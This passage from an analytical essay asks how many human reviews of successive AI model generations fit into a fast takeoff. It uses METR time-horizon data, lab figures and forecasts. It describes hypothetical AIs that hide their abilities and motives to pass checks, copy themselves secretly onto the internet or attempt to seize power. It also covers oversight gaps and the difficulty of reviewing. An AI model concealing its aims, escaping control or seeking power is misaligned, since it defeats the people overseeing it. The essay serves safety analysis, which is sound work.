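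But Christiano granted that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He wrote that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions. In the 2021 discussion, he also said that a fast takeoff makes preparation more useful. He and the people who wanted a theory of successor trust agreed that people need to work out more beforehand when they have fewer chances to learn by checking.

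### How many reviews fit into a takeoff

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superhuman AI is twelve doublings of capability away and that each generation covers three of them. Each model is then eight times as capable as the one before, and the fourth is superhuman. If capability doubles every four months, a new generation arrives every twelve months and reaching superhuman AI takes four years. If it doubles every two weeks, a new generation arrives every six weeks and reaching superhuman AI takes 24 weeks.

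Suppose also that a proper review takes twelve weeks. At the slower pace, people finish each review about nine months before the next model is due. At the faster pace, only two reviews fit into the climb. People can examine only every second model, so they have half as many checkpoints, and each model they examine is six doublings, or 64 times, stronger than the last one they examined. This larger jump weakens the main reason for expecting them to judge a new model well, which was that it would closely resemble one they already knew.

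Smaller steps between models would not solve this. If the company put a new model to use at every doubling, there would be twelve models and still time for only two reviews. While people carry out one review, capability rises by

length of review ÷ time per doubling.

Unless development waits for the reviewers, the jump between one review and the next will be at least about 0.7 doublings at the slower pace and six at the faster, whatever model sizes developers choose.

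Extra staff would also help less than one might hope. In the fast case, four teams could each check one model in parallel, but the first team would still report twelve weeks after its model arrived, just as the company was putting the third model to use. By then the first model would already have helped to build two others, so the report could still be a valuable warning but would no longer be a checkpoint.

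A constant pace is itself a simplification, since AI that helps with research should shorten the wait for the next model. Suppose that the first interval between generations lasts six months and each later one is 0.7 times as long as the one before. The intervals form a geometric series, and their sum is

6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months.

However many generations there are, they all arrive within those 20 months.

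| Interval | Length in months | Months left in the series afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Only the first four intervals last two months or more, and only the first three have room for a twelve-week review. Training a model takes some minimum time, so no real series could continue forever. Still, all the generations after the fourth interval together have to fit into less than five months.

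How much this matters depends on which model is the first that could do irreparable harm. If it is the fourth, people have had time for a two-month review in every interval before it. If it is the tenth, the last six generations arrive in little more than four months, and most of the models between the fourth and the tenth go unchecked.

In his discussion with Cotra, Christiano imagined an even faster acceleration, with AI output doubling once a year for several years, then in six months and then in three after AI takes over the research. If the halving continued, all the doublings after the takeover would fit into a single year. This sequence came from a simplified model in which AI can fully replace human researchers. Christiano thought a takeoff that followed it without any earlier effect on the physical economy was unlikely but coherent. Someone who believes in gradual progress can therefore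 accept the possibility of a takeoff whose last stage leaves no time for a twelve-week review.

### What would change the number

AI could speed up the reviews. In the accelerating example, four intervals are long enough for a two-month review, six for a one-month review, and ten for a six-day review. Each halving of the review time adds only about two checkpoints, because the intervals halve every two generations.

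The time people need also limits how short a review can be. Suppose a review takes twelve weeks, and AI can do ten weeks of that work ten times as fast, but people need the other two weeks to read the results and decide. The review then takes three weeks, and no improvement in the AI can bring it below two. To go faster, people would have to trust the AI's verdict without going through the evidence.

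In 2021, Yudkowsky raised a similar bottleneck when he asked Christiano whether AI research would count as twice as fast if everything sped up except the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano answered that he meant the speed of the whole system, including its bottlenecks. Human reviewers can be such a bottleneck. Although takeoff speed limits how many checks are possible, the checks also limit that speed if companies wait for them.

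A shortage of computing power might lengthen the intervals, depending on how much better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Davidson's framework combines the two in a measure called effective compute, which can keep rising while the supply of chips stands still. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the hardware might bring advanced AI forward by only about three months, while Christiano guessed about a year. If Yudkowsky is closer, restricting chips would add little time for checking. Davidson also notes that automating a share of the economy's tasks takes both a good enough AI and enough computing power to run many copies of it. A company short of chips might therefore have a model that could speed up its research but be unable to run enough copies to do so.

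Companies could also stop work on the next model until each twelve-week review is over. Four reviews would add 48 weeks at either pace, lengthening the time to superhuman AI from four years to just under five at the slower pace and from 24 weeks to 72 at the faster one. At the faster pace, a competitor that skipped the reviews would have superhuman AI after 24 weeks, when the careful company had only just built its second model. Waiting therefore causes the largest proportional delay in the case where people most need it. Some companies' safety policies specify a rate of progress that calls for extra precautions.

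The timing of a delay also matters. In the accelerating example, six extra months before the first model add no checkpoints during takeoff, but six extra months after the fourth interval more than double the time that remains. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers whether reaching advanced AI soon might be safest, provided the takeoff is slow and continuous, and finds a stronger case for this than its authors had expected.

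Delay can also make the next jump larger. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds. The unused abilities would have built up, and people would start using them all at once. A pause adds checkpoints only if people use it to examine models and then resume in steps they can still check.

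### When another checkpoint helps

A company can always increase its number of checkpoints by giving each less time. Twelve four-week reviews take as long in total as four twelve-week reviews, but if a problem takes six weeks of testing to find, none of the four-week reviews will find it. People need informative checks, meaning checks where an unsafe model would be likely to produce a different result from a safe one.

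The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario, which avoids getting caught, would pass every uninformative check. The company would grow more confident with each pass but learn nothing about what the AI would do once it could hide everything. More tests of the same kind would not help because, as Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 Open Philanthropy conversation, a far more capable system is no longer a sample from the same population as the systems already tested.

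Christiano gave a partial answer in his 2022 essay. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training works against any system that hides its abilities in order to strike later. So by the time an AI could design molecular machines, people would have seen an earlier one do something only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect tests of ability to be informative. There is less reason to expect tests to reveal an AI's aims, because it could show all its abilities while hiding its motives. Christiano accepted that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence.

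An informative check must also come in time. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism, holds that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Suppose that in the fast example, the first model people could not shut down arrives in week 18, after nine doublings. The two reviews end in weeks 12 and 24, so only the first ends early enough to prevent a fatal failure. At the slower pace, nine doublings take three years. By then people have finished reviewing the first two generations, and they can examine the third before using it.

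Nobody knows in advance where that point lies, and a company might pass it between two checkpoints. Yudkowsky sketched one way this could happen, stressing that it was only one possibility among many. A company uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, then sets the next version to work on improving itself. The results excite the staff, who give it ten times the computing power. The system it builds realises that it should conceal its abilities and sets up a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. A checkpoint tied to public release would come only after several generations had been built inside the company.

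An early failure could still give people a warning. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that tries to seize power with only a ten per cent chance of success, because it expects stronger AIs to follow and thinks this is its best opportunity. If it failed, people would learn something that ordinary tests had not shown them. But the essay argues that an AI with a 95 per cent chance of success would be in a significantly new situation, so measures that had stopped the weaker AI might not work on it. Yudkowsky said in a comment on Arbital that his main worry about his disagreement with Christiano over learning systems was whether anyone could test it before the critical stage.

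## How fast AI is advancing now and what forecasters expect

How many human checkpoints remain depends on how fast AI is improving and how long that pace lasts. On the best-known measure, AI has so far improved in fairly small steps, which supports the premise that progress is gradual, but those steps now come faster than they did two years ago. The newest models are too capable for many of the existing tests to measure well. Forecasts of when AI will take over its own development range from 2027 to 2040 or later.

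### The length of tasks AI can complete

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI model six times and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

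A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that take people two hours and that a program can score. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the model can work alone for two hours or do whatever a person does in that time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

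Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks a year later, which is three doublings. Forecasts based on the older trend soon looked too cautious. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May of that year, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

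With the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubling every four months, a company that replaces its best model every three months gets a model that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the last one could. By this measure at least, successive models need not differ much, and a reviewer who has just finished with one will find the next fairly familiar.

But difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that AI has almost as much trouble with tasks that take people two minutes as with those that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally large in any sense that matters to a reviewer.

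The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent each time, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and had estimated the others.

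Measurements of the newest models depend on those tasks. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set, because a model that succeeds at nearly every task gives little indication of where it would start to fail. Mythos Preview's horizon may have been 16 hours or far more, so nobody could say how large a step it was from Opus 4.6. The record of small steps therefore doesn't cover the newest models, for which it would be most useful.

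In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. So for now, reviewers who need new tests for a new model have to design them themselves.

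### A doubled pace, on some kinds of work

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

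Outsiders can't fully assess these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers move faster.

AI performs much worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. If results like these are the better guide, AI will do research unaided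 later than METR's trend suggests, and reviewers have more time.

### Why releases miscount generations

Companies now release models every few weeks or months. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic's leading models came further apart. According to Clark's *Automating AI Research*, the company reported test results for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April.

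Counting releases can overstate the number of generations, since a release may be only a cheaper or smaller version of a model the company already has. Four releases in seven weeks are not necessarily four increasingly capable successors, but they still add to the reviewers' work. METR says measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no figure for.

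A count of public releases can also be too low, or at least late, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before outsiders could. METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes observations dated 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 9 November. By then, METR considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A model can help build its successor during the weeks before its release is announced.

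Unreleased models also change how the trend looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Outsiders may therefore be wrong about both the number of generations and how much each improves on the last.

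### What forecasters expect

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives about a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, one of the most capable models of its time will train its own successor without human involvement. He gives 30 per cent for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. His main evidence is that AI can already do most of the engineering in AI development. He does not expect it sooner because AI research sometimes needs unorthodox ideas, and AI has not yet produced transformative ones. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

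Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics, from a model that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to one that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

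Patel accepts that AI has shown little talent for asking deep new questions in mathematics, but thinks AI research needs that talent less. A company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and it can find out by trying it. Models could plausibly improve quickly this way, but reviewers would be no better able to explain why the more capable models behave as they do.

Christiano did more than anyone to develop the reply that humans can check each model generation, but he now sees little time left for such checks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause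 work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. He always held that gradual progress could still finish fast, but his call for a pause suggests that he does not trust checks to keep up at the present speed.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, two other forecasters disagreed less than their host had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at around 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

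The Anthropic Institute's essay by Clark and Marina Favaro describes three possible futures without giving them probabilities. In one, progress stalls because larger models stop bringing large gains or chips and electricity run short. People could then examine today's models for as long as they liked. Clark and Favaro think this is unlikely, since none of the abilities they can measure has levelled off.

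They think AI will more likely do most of the development work while people still choose research directions and judge results. People could still check each model generation in that future, but they would struggle to keep up. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the code.

In the remaining scenario, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power sets the pace. People would shift most of their effort to oversight and verification. Since no other part of the process would have to wait for a person, the number of human checks would depend on whether the company made the process stop for them.

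### Reasons to expect slower progress

Faster researchers do not speed up research by the same factor, because they have to test their ideas, and experiments use computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally. The rate at which researchers find better algorithms is then proportional to

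√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple that rate, and a hundred times as fast to raise it tenfold. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep speeding up just to hold the new pace.

Using the same model, Cotra concludes that if progress at Anthropic has doubled despite these limits, AI may already be making its researchers about ten times as fast, though she stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The shortage of computing power does slow progress, but a doubled pace would suggest that AI is already doing much to offset it.

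Erdil finds the evidence too weak to expect that AI, working with a fixed pool of chips and data, could keep improving its own efficiency until ten years of progress fitted into about six months. At one generation every three months, ten years of progress is 40 generations. If they all arrived within six months, there would be time for only two twelve-week reviews.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects early in 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a broader case. He agrees that models now help to improve their successors but expects friction to absorb much of the gain, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He argues that AI is good at improving a single number, such as a model's error rate on a test, whereas the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Thousands of similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions, and few people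 could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. He also expects that people will still decide who gets to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Lambert illustrates the point about parallel agents with Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 5.3 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the job can't get done more than ten times as fast, because the other tenth of the work takes as long as before. On this view, the time between model generations would never shrink to almost nothing, and people could keep checking each new model for years. But the checks are part of the slow tenth, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut them.

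Lambert expected these frictions to prevent a takeoff. METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence against that, but it isn't decisive, because METR relied largely on well-defined tasks, where Lambert also expected AI to do well, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI might automate AI research but denies that superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but hardly any record of the steps involved, and learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when the data don't exist. Simulations can't fill the gap either, because an AI confined to a data centre cannot tell whether its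 simulated customers or voters behave like real ones.

On SWE-bench, a standard coding test, automatic graders already accept many solutions that the software's maintainers would reject, and Reed puts the share at almost half. He expects isolated research to keep raising scores with little improvement outside the laboratory. Broader ability would have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

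If Reed is right, a company would have to put each model into wide use before it could build a much more capable one. Release would then be a natural checkpoint, because people would see how the model behaved in the meantime. The argument is weaker for coding and AI research, which AI can practise inside a data centre. A model that excelled only at these could still build successors quickly, and might be very good at breaking into computers. Reed's point also applies to safety tests. If training improves whatever a company measures, a model's safety scores may rise without the model becoming any safer.

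### How many checks each forecast leaves

The table shows how many proper reviews people could finish before each forecast event, again assuming that each takes twelve weeks and that they do them one after another from the start of December 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | By | Probability | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2027 | One in three, if nothing slows | 4 |
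| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2027 | Slightly over half | 4 |
| Clark | A leading model trains its successor unaided | End of 2027 | 30% | 4 |
| Clark | The same | End of 2028 | 60% | 9 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | End of 2028 | About 20% | 9 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Start of 2030 | None given | 13 |
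| Erdil | Full automation | Start of 2040 | About half | 56 |

The forecasts concern different events, and some of them would happen when it was already too late for a failed check to help. The table also counts reviews, not model generations, and generations may arrive faster. If the doubling time for task length fell from four months to two, each review would span about 1.4 doublings instead of 0.7.

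Erdil's forecast is the most favourable to relying on checks, but even he gives little reason to count on 56 reviews. He gives about one chance in five to an explosion that would leave time for nine at most. A company that would not accept a 20 per cent risk of running out of checks therefore has to plan for about nine on Erdil's numbers, and for no more than four on Clark's, since he gives 30 per cent by the end of 2027. If the checks are meant only to keep people safe until somebody finds a theory of successor trust, somebody has to find it within about two years on Erdil's numbers, or about one on Clark's.

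## How much of building a new model people still do

A company with time for four or nine reviews also needs reviewers who understand what they are reviewing. At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code, and at OpenAI, AI agents work more hours than the research staff. People still choose the goals and decide whether to use the result. This could be enough for human checks to substitute for a theory of successor trust, because people can check a model they did not build. But people used to learn much of what a reviewer needs to know by building models.

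### Who does each step

Toner, Beers and colleagues split AI research work between two kinds of staff in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses Epoch AI's list of six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Neither breakdown has a separate category for reviewing changes or for deciding whether to use a finished model. The table adds these two steps, which the checking reply depends on most.

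| Step | Who does it now | How this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | People | Statements by Anthropic and OpenAI; OpenAI's analysis of what its agents produce |
| Designing experiments | People and AI; AI alone in at least one project | A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 |
| Writing code | Mostly AI | Anthropic's count of the lines it adds to its codebase |
| Running training | People, with AI watching experiments and fixing faults | OpenAI's usage data; examples from Anthropic |
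| Reviewing changes | AI and people; people can't keep up | Anthropic's account of its own practice |
| Testing the result | People design most tests; AI does much of the grading | The workshop report by Toner and colleagues |
| Deciding on use | People | A statement by OpenAI |

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence, because a one-paragraph plan may guide thousands of lines of code, so a small share of the output could still have a large influence.

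Once people have set a goal and a way to measure success, AI can do most of the rest. In Anthropic's April project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents did far better than two human researchers did in a week, though the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

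AI's part in running training is harder to measure. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a few lines of explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Monitoring experiments makes up a much larger share of the output of OpenAI's agents than it did in January. Neither company's account shows how often agents miss faults.

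### What the companies' figures measure

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

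Neither figure shows how much code people still write. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are presumably not typing more than they did then. The remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically and some of Claude's work that Anthropic's records miss.

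Staff estimates of how much AI helps them depend on what they are asked. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company considers somewhat too high. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

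In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure measures who directs the work, so people might review all of the work Claude leads or hardly any of it.

By OpenAI's measure, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. The ratio doesn't show what share of the research AI does, because an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's. It does limit supervision, because even if everyone spent the whole workday watching agents, each eight hours of agent work would get only about two hours and 35 minutes of human attention.

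Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

Interventions matter to the checking reply because each one is also a small check, in which a researcher has looked at the work and found something wrong or missing. Nobody plans these checks, and they become rarer as agents improve. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. Over six months, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76 per cent, as judged by another copy of Claude. The fall in interventions could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that staff have stopped looking closely.

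Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described one October report on the companies' self-improvement work as a rare look inside. Better data might not settle disagreements about the future, because participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how AI research works, and the same figures could support opposite forecasts.

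### Choosing the next step

Research consists largely of decisions about what to try next, and Anthropic has tested how well Claude makes them. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's idea 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

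Since the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, many sensible alternatives would have looked better. Anthropic therefore checked the judge for bias by running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The low figure suggests that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's ideas, but it also shows that the 64 per cent depends heavily on the choice of moments.

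Suppose that researchers go astray at a share q of such moments and choose well at the rest. A model that made every decision would then have the better idea in a share of cases equal to

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q).

Claude would improve on the researchers overall only if q, the share of the time they went wrong, were above about 68 per cent. This estimate is rough because it leaves out moments when the researcher's choice was neither good nor bad. The judge also had to compare a path that somebody had followed with one that nobody had tried.

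The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, because both models faced the same kind of test. For now, Claude seems more useful as an adviser to researchers than as a replacement for them. A researcher would gain most by following its advice only after making a bad choice, but researchers often can't tell that a choice was bad until later.

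### Leaving the building and keeping the checking

The premise that people check every model generation does not require them to write any code. They could leave all the building to AI, examine what it produces and reject any model that fails. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, compare the use of AI in research to the move to higher-level programming languages. With these languages, a program called a compiler writes the computer's instructions for the programmer, but the finished software still does roughly what the programmer wanted.

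Programmers rarely check a compiler's output, because a compiler does one fixed job and many people have used it. A new model has no such record, so if people let it build the next model, they have more reason to keep checking its work than with a compiler.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By this definition, a manager who can reject a new model but cannot follow the evidence about it lacks oversight. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

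Automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review. AI systems leave extensive records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But automation could also widen the gap, because AI produces more work to review and the company may decide it needs fewer researchers. Researchers may also use the time they save to build faster.

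The bottleneck in human code review at Anthropic is partly reassuring, because it shows that people still review code. But an engineer who spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share at the same speed. To spend less time than that, the engineer can read faster, read a smaller share, or let AI do some of the reading.

Competition makes it harder to delay the work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They divided the path their participants expected into three stages: AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally completes whole research cycles by itself. The companies' figures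 for 2026 fit the middle stage. One professor predicted that once AI could complete the cycle, people would become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They are not a representative sample of the field, because the interviewers invited 182 people and chose some of them for their work on self-improvement. But Toner and colleagues also expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the consequences. A company under that pressure could keep people as reviewers in name while giving them less time and information.

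### Whether a reviewer who did not build the model knows where to look

Outsiders can find mistakes that insiders have missed, even if they did not help build the model. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff about the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was small, that its questions were poorly framed and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

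Finding out how a company builds its models takes more help from the people who build them. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

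The reviewers and the company could also disagree after seeing the same material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's reviewers could ask employees where to look, but those employees may know less if AI builds the model. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to leave fewer results that people can read, and report that researchers already find it hard to fully understand what today's AI systems produce. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to find errors.

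Some of Anthropic's staff describe something like this. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These individual remarks do not show how common the problem is. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about their use of AI. It found that engineers got much more done and could do tasks beyond their normal expertise. Some also worried about losing their skills, according to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*. Working outside their expertise clearly helps engineers build more, but it also makes them responsible for code they are less qualified to judge.

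Knowledge of where things go wrong may also spread less within a company. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their questions to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves researchers time, but the experts who used to answer their questions now hear about fewer failures. Those experts would be natural people to ask for help examining a new model.

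A reviewer can partly make up for this by choosing tests that do not depend on how the model works inside. A company could also keep some researchers doing hands-on work so that they can still review such work, though this would take time that a competitor might not spend. Either way, the company would need to know whether its reviewers were still finding faults.

### Whether review by AI counts as a human check

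Anthropic has responded to the bottleneck partly with an automated reviewer, a version of Claude that checks proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge them. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool could add to human review.

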